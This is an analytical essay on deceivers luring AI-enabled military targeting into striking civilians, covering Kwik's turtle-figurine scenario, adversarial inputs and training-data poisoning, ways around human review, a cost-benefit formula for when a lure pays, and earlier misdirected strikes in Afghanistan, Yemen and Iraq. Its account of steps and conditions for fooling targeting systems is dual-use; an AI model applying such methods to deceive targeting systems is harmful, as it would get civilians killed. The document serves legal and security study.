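# Luring automated targeting into striking civilians for propaganda or legal advantage

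## How the scheme works and what it needs

Armed forces now use software to find and rank targets, and in some cases to strike them, which gives their enemies a reason to deceive it. Most deception in war hides soldiers or wastes the enemy's ammunition. In this scheme, by contrast, one party (the deceiver) plants a cue (the lure) that makes civilians or a civilian site look like a military target. Its enemy (the striking force) attacks them, and the deceiver then uses the deaths against the striking force in the media or in legal proceedings. So far the whole scheme appears only in hypothetical legal scenarios, though several of its parts exist.

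The fullest account of the scheme is a fictional scenario that opens the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a post by Jonathan Kwik, who researches international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague. A party named Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI sentry guns that have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One Friday the guns kill dozens of people on their way home from market, each holding a turtle figurine that a vendor had handed out that morning. There is an immediate media outcry, and Alpha takes all the guns out of service. Weeks later, investigators work out that Alpha's opponent, Beta, made the figurines, smuggled them into town and deliberately gave them to civilians because the guns' software classified each turtle as a rifle. Kwik took the turtle from a laboratory experiment in which an image classifier did make that mistake.

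Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, calls this strategy the civilian false positive: a deception meant to make the enemy's system attack civilians. It has six steps: the deceiver plants the cue, the machine nominates the civilians as a target, a person reviews the nomination, a weapon strikes, the deaths become public, and the deceiver gains something from them. In the story, Alpha's guns fire without human review, which makes it an easier case than many real ones would be.

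### The cue and the machine's nomination

How much access the deceiver needs to the enemy's software depends on the kind of lure. An adversarial input is an object, image or signal designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. It requires no access to the system, since the deceiver changes only something in the surroundings, as Beta did with the turtles. Poisoning requires some access to the model's training data, which the deceiver tampers with so that the model errs later. A third route is through the information that a system reads while in use. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that targeting software tends to work better the more data it takes in, including commercial and public data, but that taking in more data also leaves it more exposed. The lure may concern a place as well as a person. The Asser Institute (2024), summarizing Kwik's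 work, gives the example of a hospital that a system misclassifies as a target.

To lure a strike, Beta had to make a system it did not own mislabel particular people or a particular building as a target. Kwik's longer article explains why this is hard. Causing just any error is relatively simple, but causing a chosen one is harder, and a deceiver without access to the system often cannot even learn what label it has assigned. Soldiers hiding from a camera can manage without knowing, because any label other than "soldier" will do. Kwik's remark that Beta needed no AI weapons of its own, only a 3D printer and a talented technical team, therefore seems to make the scheme sound too easy.

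The effect of a nomination depends on the system. Automated targeting means software that detects, classifies, ranks or engages targets, with or without a human decision before the strike. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide. The American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets and recommends weapons, and that it produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran. A lure aimed at such a system has to put a false target on a list that people will read, or raise the rank of one already there.

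An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human decision. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, this means that its user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The US military's policy, Directive 3000.09, has almost the same wording, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, holds that no one can agree on what the term means. Both armies in Ukraine routinely fly drones that are hard to classify because an operator picks the target but software takes over for the last seconds, in case jamming cuts the radio link.

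Weapons that select their own targets have already killed civilians. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and selected a target, most likely propane tanks that its software had been trained to recognize. It missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, killing three people. Hindustan Times, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation, quotes the analyst Kateryna Bondar as calling it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The account mentions no lure, but the drone was the kind of weapon the turtle story requires, one that searches for a category of object and attacks without a human command.

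### Human review and the strike

If a person must approve a nominated target before a strike, the lure has to get past that person too. American officials say a person always makes that decision. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This may change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 under which people currently initiate actions, but which foresees systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor.

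A fixed target chosen well ahead goes through several checks. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that military lawyers scrutinize the US target lists and that reviewers look over each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, the images are commonly sent for closer analysis by computer vision software.

The standards for this check come from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction requires a party to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan and decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate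 ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that these rules already bind the users of autonomous weapons, although the states that met in Geneva in November 2026 again put off talks on a dedicated treaty and gave themselves two more years of discussion.

Beta's turtles would probably fail against a reviewer who applies these rules. Their pattern worked on software but meant nothing to a person, so anyone watching the guns' video would have seen villagers carrying toys. To survive human review, a lure must also look right to the reviewer, unless he doesn't look carefully because he is short of time or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People do sometimes accept a machine's suggestion. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system, fed with both intercepts and public data,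 led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

Proportionality is a further obstacle when the scheme makes a building, rather than a person, look like a military target. A villager who appears to carry a rifle is taken for a combatant and so isn't counted as a civilian. But families inside a supposed headquarters still look like civilians, and a reviewer who can see them may call off the strike even if he believes the building is a headquarters.

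At the time of the strike, the deceiver needs little except for civilians to be present. That is nearly certain when the weapon is an autonomous gun beside a market road. It is harder to ensure when the system produces a target list, because hours or days may pass between nomination and attack, and the striking force chooses when to attack.

### Publicity and gain

In the story, Beta doesn't have to seek publicity, because journalists come on their own. But it does need the figurines' role to stay hidden for a while. People learn immediately about the deaths and that the guns were Alpha's, but they learn about the figurines' role only weeks later, after Alpha has withdrawn the guns. If someone had examined one of the turtle figurines on the first evening, the outrage might have turned on Beta.

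The delay is likely to be real. Kwik observes that the striking force is probably the only party able to analyze what went wrong, because it physically controls the system. So the claim that the enemy tricked the software comes from the accused and rests on records that outsiders cannot inspect. The striking force would say much the same thing whether it was telling the truth or looking for an excuse.

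Kwik identifies two gains for the deceiver in the turtle case. Alpha loses legitimacy, especially because its own weapons seem to have gone out of control, and it loses confidence in a weapon that had worked. The second gain alone would hardly justify the effort. Kwik concedes that a drop in accuracy, whatever the errors, is often enough to make an army shelve a system, and such a drop is much easier to cause than strikes on civilians. Only the loss of legitimacy gives a deceiver a reason to want civilians in particular killed.

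If any step fails, the deceiver doesn't gain the propaganda or legal advantage, and a failure late in the sequence may leave evidence of a crime. Kwik argues that handing out the turtles would itself be an unlawful attack on civilians. But in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, treats the wider question of who becomes the attacker as unsettled.

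### What the lure is easily confused with

The lure differs from human shielding, though commentators may confuse them because both put civilians in the way of enemy fire. A party that uses human shields wants the presence of civilians to deter an attack on a real military target. The deceiver succeeds only if the enemy attacks, and there need not be a military target nearby. The two can look alike after a strike, since a party whose shield failed may publicize the deaths just as eagerly. One useful question is whether there was anything military at the site.

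Shielding also has machine versions, which work in the opposite way to a lure by making the enemy's software spare something it could lawfully attack. Kwik imagines a system that cancels its attack because it detects dozens of civilians who are not there. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei, describes an uncrewed convoy that the enemy's AI mistakes for a medical one, so it gets through and then releases armed drones. Lawyers discuss such cases as possible perfidy, the prohibited betrayal of an enemy's trust in legal protection.

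Decoys are harder to tell apart from lures. A decoy is meant to waste or divert the enemy's fire. Kwik calls the AI version an agnostic false positive, because the party using it does not care whether the enemy hits a bus or a tree, so long as its own tank survives. Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, recalls the dummy parachutists that the Allies dropped over inhabited parts of Normandy on D-Day to draw German troops away from the beaches. He then asks what follows if false signals made by AI persuade an enemy that forces are present where there are actually civilians. The result could be identical to that of a lure. The only difference is the deceiver's intent, since a party using a decoy would have been content for the shells to land in an empty field.

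Kwik admits that such intent is difficult to prove, and would infer it from how the deception worked technically. A deceiver that hid a trigger in the enemy's model and could choose when to set it off almost certainly intended the result. A crude false signal would be much weaker evidence of intent.

In a staged incident, one side fakes an atrocity, or commits one and blames the other. A lure requires the enemy to carry out a real strike. The accusation that follows is awkward to answer because most of it is true. The striking force did fire, and the fragments are from its munitions, so it can dispute only why the strike happened.

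The last explanation is honest error, which involves no deception and must be by far the most common. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that systems based on statistical inference always have some margin of error, even without tampering. Human records also go out of date. The US missile that killed at least 168 people at a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 was reportedly fired on outdated intelligence, whatever part AI played. Some misidentifications will therefore look like the result of a lure when there was none, and a force that has made an ordinary mistake has a motive to suggest there was one.

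### What has happened so far

A short web and news search on 4 December 2026 found no confirmed or alleged case of a party carrying out the whole scheme against AI-enabled targeting, though it did not cover the wars in Gaza, Lebanon and Yemen separately. Some elements of the scheme exist on their own. Armies use decision-support systems at scale, at least one autonomous drone has killed civilians, and, in experiments, researchers have made classifiers label harmless objects as weapons. Kwik, Corn and a few other lawyers have written about the whole scheme as a hypothetical.

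It is unclear how reassuring this is, because a successful lure would look like a malfunction, and armies do not always know which of their strikes involved AI. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said the force had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. A force that cannot tell whether it used AI is unlikely to notice that someone misled the software.

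The cases may also be missing because the scheme is difficult. Kwik wrote in 2024 that the turtle incident was already technically possible. He has good evidence that classifiers make such mistakes and that armies are fielding weapons that use classifiers. He has less evidence that an outsider could cause a specific mistake, on the day of the market, in a military system they had never examined.

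## What the luring side gains when its enemy kills civilians

Luring a strike onto civilians is hard, so it makes sense only if the deaths would help the deceiver a great deal. The deaths may move local people to the deceiver's side, turn allies and voters against the striking force, prompt courts and arms suppliers to act against that force, and lead its commanders to withdraw the weapon that fired. Social scientists have studied the first effect closely, though in wars where nobody is known to have used such a lure. There is less evidence on the other three.

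### Local support and recruits

Political scientists call the strategy of getting an enemy to harm civilians provocation. In *The Strategies of Terrorism*, Kydd and Walter (2006) write that most violent groups are much more hostile to the government than the people they claim to represent are. So the group attacks, hoping that the government will hit back in a way that harms those people. If it does, moderates may decide that the group was right about the government. Kydd and Walter's example is the Basque separatist group ETA. For years Madrid responded to its attacks by repressing the Basque community, which turned many Basques against the government even if they did not condone the attacks.

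*The Propaganda of the Deed* (Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson, 2007) presents a formal model in which an extremist faction competes with a more moderate one for the same population. The government's response can push people towards the extremists by damaging the economy or by changing what people believe about the government's motives. Kydd and Walter explain that beliefs change because a government that could have struck precisely but chose not to has shown that it does not care about the people it hit. The model does not predict that provocation always works, and Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson point out that support for real groups has both risen and fallen after campaigns of violence. Washington University in St. Louis adds in its summary of the study that when such a group operates inside an ethnic or religious enclave, governments find it especially hard to fight the group without seeming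 indifferent to civilians.

A lure would aim at the same result by deception. A provoked government knows roughly what it is doing, and the population learns something true about it from its response. A lured force believes it is firing at soldiers, but the population wrongly concludes that it shoots villagers or doesn't care whom it shoots. The model's second route would still work as long as people believed this.

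Luring could also work against enemies that do not respond to provocation. Kydd and Walter argue that provocation needs a government capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government prepared to commit genocide would destroy the people whose support the group wants, while one strictly committed to human rights would not retaliate indiscriminately. But a lure does not depend on the striking force's willingness to be brutal, so even a careful army might fall for one. Kydd and Walter advise governments to respond to provocation with precise strikes based on better intelligence, but this advice is less useful when the deceiver has corrupted the intelligence.

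Luring also differs from provocation because it draws the enemy's fire onto other people, while provocation invites retaliation against the group itself. *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks* (Carter, 2012) studies when groups want that retaliation and when they choose tactics to avoid it.

Still, a single lured strike would be weak compared with the campaigns of repression the theory describes. It would do little economic damage, and people might see it as a mistake, especially if the striking force was known to be careful. The deceiver would probably need several such strikes, or one in addition to many ordinary errors.

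### Evidence from Iraq and Afghanistan

*Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) is the most detailed test of how civilian deaths affect an insurgency. It uses weekly data from Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. The data on civilian deaths come from Iraq Body Count, a nonprofit that compiles media, hospital and morgue reports, and the data on about 169,000 insurgent attacks come from the records of the US-led Coalition.

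Violent places have both more attacks and more civilian deaths, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that one causes the other. Condra and Shapiro dealt with this problem by relying on chance. They argue that, after accounting for a district's recent violence, it is largely random whether a stray round hits a civilian. Their data give this some support. The number of attacks in a district one week strongly predicted the number the next week (a correlation of 0.95), but the number of civilians killed by the Coalition barely predicted the next week's number (0.04).

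Insurgents attacked more after the Coalition killed civilians and less after killing civilians themselves. When Condra and Shapiro compared weeks in districts with similar recent histories of violence, each civilian killed by the Coalition predicted 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people in the following week. The median incident killed two civilians, which corresponds to about 0.9 extra attacks in a district of average size. The increase lasted between two and five weeks.

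The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. In the study's main regression, the corresponding figure is only 0.0027 attacks per 100,000 people, about sixty times smaller. On that estimate, it would take more than sixty typical incidents to produce one extra attack. Condra and Shapiro attribute the difference between the two results to the different samples and estimators. They found the effect only in the more urban districts.

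Their explanation is that people angry with the Coalition told it less about the insurgents. Roadside bombings and rifle attacks, which neighbors can see coming and report, increased, but rocket fire and other attacks from a distance did not. If this is right, a deceiver benefits only where it has fighters near where the civilians died. A government directing a lure from abroad would gain nothing from residents' silence if it had no fighters nearby.

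In Afghanistan, by contrast, Condra, Felter and colleagues found no short-run increase in violence after civilian deaths, and no increase after distant events such as errant air strikes (*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, 2010). They conclude that propaganda did not drive the reaction to civilian deaths, and their results point instead to slower, local recruitment. This counts against part of the scheme, because a deceiver who publicizes deaths wants people far away to react. But the study measured insurgent violence, so it does not rule out an effect on opinion abroad.

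*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) measured attitudes toward the Taliban and ISAF, the NATO-led force, in 204 villages in the Pashtun provinces where the Taliban were strongest. Asking people outright whether they supported the Taliban would have been dangerous and produced few honest answers, so interviewers asked 2,754 men what they thought of several proposed reforms, such as prison reform. They told one randomly assigned group that the Taliban backed the reforms, told another that ISAF did, and named no backer to a third. The differences between the groups' answers showed how much each side's backing changed the men's support for the reforms.

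Men harmed by ISAF supported it less and the Taliban more. Men harmed by the Taliban supported the Taliban only slightly less and did not support ISAF more. Lyall and his colleagues attribute this difference to group loyalty. They argue that people excuse harm done by their own side as forced by circumstances, but take harm done by outsiders as proof of what outsiders are like.

The men also assigned blame in a way that would help a deceiver. In their earlier working paper, Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011) report that 37 percent said ISAF had harmed them or their families in the past year and 33 percent said the Taliban had. Yet ISAF recorded the Taliban as responsible for 89 percent of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010. Much of the gap may arise because the survey counted property damage and ISAF did not. But Lyall and his colleagues suggest that some villagers also blamed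 ISAF for Taliban bombs, reasoning that the bombs were there only because ISAF was. By the same reasoning, a town that knew about the turtle figurines might still blame the army that had put guns beside its market road.

I would not put too much weight on this one survey, however tempting the fit. -- 

The interviewers randomized only the endorsements, not who suffered harm, and men who already favored the Taliban may have been more willing to report harm from ISAF.

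Killing civilians does not always help the killers' enemy. Condra and Shapiro cite a study of Chechnya which found that random Russian artillery fire on villages reduced later insurgent activity there. They also cite research which found that the effect of Israeli house demolitions depended on whether people thought the punishment was justified. This second finding would favor the luring side, since people coming home from a market have done nothing that could justify shooting them.

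### Allies and opinion at home

Kwik, who devised the turtle story, borrows his account of the wider political gains from Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war. Schmitt observed that a side losing on the battlefield often targets civilians to break up alliances or weaken public support for the enemy's war. Kwik argues, without data, that a deceiver could get the same result through its enemy's weapons, and that the effect would be greater because the enemy's own system had done the killing.

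Commanders and ministers take the danger of civilian casualties seriously. Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, told Congress in January 2009 that civilian casualties were doing "enormous harm" in Afghanistan, and that he feared Afghans would come to see the Americans as part of the problem. A force that believes this may accept more risk to its own soldiers to spare civilians, and that restraint could help the luring side as much as any publicity.

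Voters in the attacking country seem harder to influence. In *Misfortunes of War* (2006), Eric Larson and Bogdan Savych of the American research institute RAND examined press and public reactions to civilian deaths in several US wars. They found that such incidents drew more criticism abroad but had little effect on Americans' support for the operations, largely because most Americans believed that their military was trying to avoid civilian deaths. To influence American voters, a deceiver would therefore have to undermine that belief, which one strike is unlikely to do.

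### Courts and arms suppliers

Lawfare is the use of law, legal claims or legal institutions to gain a military or political advantage. Charles Dunlap, a US Air Force lawyer, brought the word into wide use in 2001 and later defined it as using, or misusing, law as a substitute for traditional military means. He meant it as a neutral term for something any side can do. Orde Kittrie, in *Lawfare* (2016), counts a legal action as lawfare only if it aims at an effect similar to that of military force and one of its motives is to weaken or destroy an adversary. Others use the word only for legal claims they consider abusive, and critics say this makes it easy to dismiss genuine complaints.

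A deceiver who used a lured strike to bring a legal case would meet both of Kittrie's conditions for lawfare. The families of the dead would still have a genuine complaint, whatever the deceiver had done and whoever paid their lawyers. Calling the case lawfare would not settle whether the striking force had checked its target properly.

The deceiver might gain more from an investigation that opens with great publicity and then drags on than from a court case. A commander who honestly mistook civilians for soldiers is hard to convict of attacking civilians deliberately. A court case would also give the striking force a reason to release targeting-system records it would otherwise keep secret, and those records might reveal the lure.

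Arms suppliers can act faster and do not need to prove intent. After the Saudi-led coalition bombed a funeral in Yemen's capital in October 2016, the Obama administration reviewed its support for the coalition, and that December it blocked a sale of guided munitions to Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration revived the sale the following year. American officials were responding to a long series of strikes that had killed civilians, so one more strike might matter a great deal to a supplier that already has doubts but little to others.

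### Withdrawal of the weapon

When the striking force withdraws its weapon, the deceiver benefits militarily even without winning anyone's sympathy. The benefit could be large if, as Kwik expects, armies run many weapons on the same underlying model. If one weapon mistakes a toy for a rifle, the others probably will too, and a commander who does not yet know the cause has good reason to switch them all off.

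The benefit lasts only until engineers find the fault, unless the public has already turned against the weapon itself. The benefit is also less likely with a decision-support system than with a sentry gun. An army can take guns off a road in an afternoon, but if it plans its whole campaign with one piece of software, it will be more inclined to add checks and keep using it.

### When a lure would pay

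A simple condition, purely illustrative, shows how these gains compare with the costs. A lure pays if

p(aB − K) > C + eL

Here p is the chance that the strike happens, a is the chance that the striking force is blamed, and B is the deceiver's gain if that force is blamed. K is the harm that the deaths themselves do to the deceiver. C is the cost of preparation, e is the chance that the deception is exposed, and L is the deceiver's loss if it is exposed.

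Suppose that a = 0.8, B = 100, K = 20, C = 1, e = 0.1 and L = 30. A strike is then worth 80 − 20 = 60 to the deceiver, and the right side is 1 + 3 = 4. If the chance of a strike is 5 percent, the left side is 3 and the lure isn't worthwhile. At 10 percent, the left side is 6 and the lure is worthwhile. The break-even point is just under 7 percent. Even that may be hard to reach, because the lure has to deceive the machine and get past human review, and civilians must still be present when the weapon fires. If each of these had an independent 40 percent chance, the chance of all three would be 6.4 percent, slightly below break-even.

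The next table changes one number at a time. All the values are invented.

| Change to the example | aB − K | C + eL | Chance of a strike needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 4 | above 6.7% |
| The deceiver depends on the victims' community (K = 60) | 20 | 4 | above 20% |
| The audience hardly reacts (B = 30) | 4 | 4 | never pays |
| Exposure is likely (e = 0.5) | 60 | 16 | above 26.7% |
| Exposure costs little (L = 5) | 60 | 1.5 | above 2.5% |

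The condition wrongly treats its terms as independent. Exposure is more likely after a strike than after a failed attempt, because only a strike brings investigators. Exposure would also reduce the chance that the striking force gets all the blame, so a rise in e should lower a.

B and K are also connected. An insurgent group wants the support of the people it lives among, so their anger at the enemy helps it more than anyone else's. But their deaths also hurt it most, because it loses relatives, recruits and shelter. A deceiver that cares only about opinion abroad can use the deaths of people it does not depend on, perhaps from a rival community or in a country it is invading. Its K is low, but it also gains little locally and has to rely on foreign audiences, whose reaction is harder to predict.

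It is least certain how much the luring side would lose if it were exposed. Condra and Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, argue that publicizing the harm insurgents do to the people they claim to represent can reduce their support. Evidence from Iraq points the same way. *Who Takes the Blame?* found that insurgents there attacked less after they had killed civilians. A later study, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, estimates that each additional civilian casualty caused by insurgents led to about 0.2 more tips, or one for every five casualties, which could do a good deal of damage to a group that hides among civilians.

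But these reactions were weakest where the insurgents had the most sympathy. Condra and Shapiro found no reliable fall in attacks after insurgents killed civilians in Sunni districts, where the Iraqi insurgency was most popular, and Pashtun villagers largely forgave the Taliban. Those studies also concern civilians whom insurgents killed with their own weapons. After a lure, the enemy's weapons would have killed the civilians, so the deceiver's supporters could accept that the trick happened and still blame the side that fired. Exposure would probably do more harm to the deceiver's standing with foreign backers, who lack that loyalty and may not want to be associated with killing civilians.

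## Strikes misdirected onto civilians before AI

People accused each other of steering air strikes onto civilians long before software helped choose targets. The alleged cues were simple, such as a false tip from an informant or gunfire from a house where families were hidden. These older cases are the closest thing to evidence on whether a lure can work. But few are well proven, and in several the supposed deceiver wanted particular people dead and was not seeking publicity.

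The table grades seven cases. "Established" means nobody seriously contests the deception itself. "Alleged" means the claim rests mainly on people who stand to gain from it. "Disputed" means an inquiry, witnesses or officials who knew about the strike contradict the claim.

| Case | Cue | Supposed deceiver | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paktia convoy, Afghanistan, 2001 | Tip that the convoy carried Taliban leaders | A rival warlord | Alleged by interested parties |
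| Azizabad, Afghanistan, 2008 | Tip about a Taliban meeting | A rival strongman | Disputed |
| Marib, Yemen, 2010 | Intelligence about an al-Qaeda gathering | The Yemeni government | Disputed |
| Granai, Afghanistan, 2009 | Gunfire from houses with villagers inside | The Taliban | Disputed |
| Mosul, Iraq, 2017 | Snipers on a house full of hidden civilians | Islamic State | Alleged by interested parties, with some outside support |
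| London, 1944 | False reports of where flying bombs landed | Britain | Established |
| Normandy, 1944 | Dummy parachutists | The Allies | Established, but no civilian deaths shown |

### False tips

On 20 December 2001, US aircraft attacked a convoy of 10 to 12 vehicles in eastern Afghanistan. The Pentagon said the convoy was carrying Taliban leaders. Local people said the passengers were tribal elders on their way to Kabul for the inauguration of Hamid Karzai as interim leader. Estimates of the number killed range from about 50 to 65.

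Survivors blamed Padshah Khan Zadran, a warlord and longtime rival, and said his fighters had stopped the convoy at a roadblock minutes before the bombing, according to RFE/RL (2002), a US-funded broadcaster. The Christian Science Monitor's *Liabilities of using Afghan informants* quotes tribal leaders as saying that a rival forced the convoy off the main road and into the mountains, and residents as saying that he also gave the Pentagon the false information. If these accounts are true, the rival supplied the tip and then made the convoy fit it, since vehicles on a mountain track look more like fleeing fighters than guests travelling to a ceremony.

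It is unclear what checks the Americans made. The Independent reports that General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, said his forces had acted on intelligence and retaliated after someone fired two surface-to-air missiles at them. Within two days US officials had stopped flatly denying that the dead were elders and promised a full investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tones Down Denials of a Mistake* (2001). No published findings have come to light.

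Afghan government sources and tribal elders told TIME that Khan was behind this strike and another on a wedding party, which he denied. His accusers were involved in the same local politics. But TIME's *When Bad Information* also cites Western diplomats, who had less at stake, as saying that informants had tricked US special forces into bombing tribal enemies. The Los Angeles Times (2002) also attributes a series of American misjudgments in the province to flawed intelligence, probably from local people with scores to settle. The evidence that informants misdirected US strikes therefore seems stronger than the evidence that Khan was behind the convoy attack.

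The record is much fuller for Azizabad, a village in western Afghanistan that US and Afghan forces raided on the night of 21 August 2008. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (2010) describes the intelligence behind the raid. Two informants, whom a US Army sergeant called Romeo and Juliet, told him that a Taliban commander named Mullah Sadeq would attend a meeting in the village that night. The sergeant told the Marines, who said that Sadeq was on the military's target list. Another officer said that the host was Sadeq's uncle, which fitted the informants' earlier reports. That night the informants called to say that Sadeq had arrived, and the force received final approval.

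These checks mainly confirmed that Sadeq was a target and had a reason to visit. The claim that he was there that night still depended on the informants.

The host, whom a security contractor called Mr. White II, supplied guards for work around a nearby US airbase. A rival known as Mr. Pink had killed White's brother the previous December. Four days after the raid, a manager at the contractor wrote that the Americans' local source was believed to be one of Pink's men, who had pointed out White's compound. President Karzai's spokesman also blamed false information and a personal feud. The US inquiry, led by Brigadier General Michael Callan, rejected this explanation as "disingenuous, without merit". An Afghan court convicted Pink of supplying false information and sentenced him to death, but the verdict did not stand.

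The two sides disagreed about who had died. The US military first counted six dead civilians and later 33, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. acknowledges higher Afghan civilian toll in strike*. The United Nations and Afghan investigators counted between 78 and 92, as Human Rights Watch (2009) notes. Afghan officials quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon disputes reports of 90 Afghan civilians killed in US airstrike* said that the villagers had gathered for a memorial service for a tribal leader whom a rival clan had killed eight months earlier. That date matches the murder of White's brother. But the raiding force found landmines and machine guns, and US investigators counted 22 militiamen among the dead.

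Both descriptions of the gathering could be right, since a Taliban commander might well attend a memorial at his uncle's house. The tip could also have been both malicious and true, because a man who wants his rival dead has good reason to report him on a night when the Taliban really are visiting.

On 24 May 2010 a US strike in Yemen's Marib province killed the deputy governor, Jaber al-Shabwani, who was reportedly on his way to persuade al-Qaeda members to surrender. Some US officials later suspected that the Yemeni government, an ally, had deceived them. It had supplied intelligence for the strike, and al-Shabwani had fallen out with the president's family. "We think we got played," one US official told the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Naharnet's *U.S. Officials Fear They were 'Played' in 2010 Yemen Strike*. Other officials doubted there was a plot. Newser's *US Thinks Saleh Tricked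 It Into Killing Rival* reports that Yemeni officials denied knowing al-Shabwani would be there, but that his father said the government had sent him.

If this was a lure, the tip may have been accurate, because al-Qaeda men were reportedly at the meeting. The deception would have been to leave out who else was coming. A simpler explanation is that nobody on the American side checked. Airwars quotes an official involved in the operation as saying they "didn't really know who was at all those meetings".

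The strike did the Yemeni government little good. Al-Shabwani's tribe attacked the pipeline that carried Marib's oil to the coast, and the damage cost the state billions of dollars in revenue. Al-Qaeda, which nobody accuses of planting the cue, got a propaganda success, and the United States did not strike in Yemen again for a year. A deceiver would hope for these gains from luring a strike onto civilians, but al-Qaeda apparently got them without doing anything to cause the strike.

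In all three cases the supposed deceiver wanted to get rid of a rival. He would have wanted people to keep believing that the dead were Taliban or al-Qaeda, because public outrage could lead investigators to him. The cases are therefore relevant to whether someone can plant a false target, but they offer little evidence about whether anyone has done so for propaganda.

### Civilians held or hidden where a strike is expected

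US officials have accused both the Taliban and Islamic State of deliberately putting civilians where bombs would fall. On 4 May 2009, US aircraft bombed the Afghan village of Granai during a long battle with the Taliban. Six days later, General David Petraeus, the head of US Central Command, said on television that the Taliban appeared to have forced civilians to stay in houses from which they were firing. U.S. Central Command's *Commander* (2009) adds that local doctors had confirmed this to a joint US-Afghan team and that their patients had told them the same.

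Petraeus's own command then investigated and did not confirm his account. The summary that U.S. Central Command (2009) published in June contains no finding that the Taliban kept anyone in the bombed houses. It instead mentions some 300 villagers who had left with their livestock before the fighting and said that the Taliban had driven them out. The summary traces the likely civilian deaths to two night strikes by a B-1B bomber. Before each strike, the crew had watched a group of adults moving quickly through the dark at even intervals and had followed them to a building. For one of the groups, the commander on the ground also had intelligence that matched its movements to a Taliban leader's orders. But neither he nor the crew could tell whether civilians were already inside the buildings.

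Most villagers and officials who spoke to Human Rights Watch (2009) said that the fighters had left before most of the bombs fell. A minority said that some had stayed and fired occasionally. The inquiry estimated that about 26 civilians had died but accepted that there could have been more, and it praised an Afghan report that counted as many as 86.

Even if Petraeus had been right, the Taliban might have been using the villagers as shields, hoping the aircraft would not attack. The Christian Science Monitor's *US failure 'likely' caused Afghan civilian deaths, says report* describes something closer to a lure, in which the Taliban force civilians into areas they know the Americans will strike and then publicize the deaths. Nothing in the inquiry's summary suggests this happened at Granai.

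The evidence for a lure is better in Mosul. On 17 March 2017, during the battle to retake the city from Islamic State, a US aircraft dropped a single 500-pound bomb on a two-story house in the Jadidah district. The building collapsed, killing 101 people inside and four next door. Air Force Times (2017) reports that an Iraqi air controller requested the strike against two snipers and that a coalition office in Erbil approved it. Neither knew that families were inside. The Iraqi soldiers were about 100 meters away and could not see parts of the building, and bad weather had prevented aerial surveillance for two days, according to The Wire.

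Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who led the US inquiry, concluded that the bomb was too small to have caused such damage and had set off explosives that Islamic State had put in the house. *ISIS-Planted Explosives Caused Civilian Deaths in Mosul Strike* (Garamone, 2017) reports that an Iraqi inquiry agreed. In WEIS Radio's *US airstrike in Mosul caused explosion that killed more than 100*, Isler says the fighters discovered many civilians in the house, rigged the back of it with explosives and then positioned snipers to draw fire.

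On this account, Islamic State wanted its enemy to kill civilians, which makes Mosul the closest of the older cases to the full scheme. It differs from the story of the turtle figurines because the snipers were real fighters, so the coalition was right that the house held a military target. But the coalition did not know that the house also held more than a hundred civilians. The case is also close to a staged incident, since Islamic State's own explosives would have caused most of the deaths.

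The physical evidence supports the claim about explosives better than the claim about motive. Fighters might rig a house to kill the soldiers who enter it, and snipers use tall buildings anyway. The two inquiries were also not independent, because Iraqi forces had asked for the strike and an American aircraft had carried it out.

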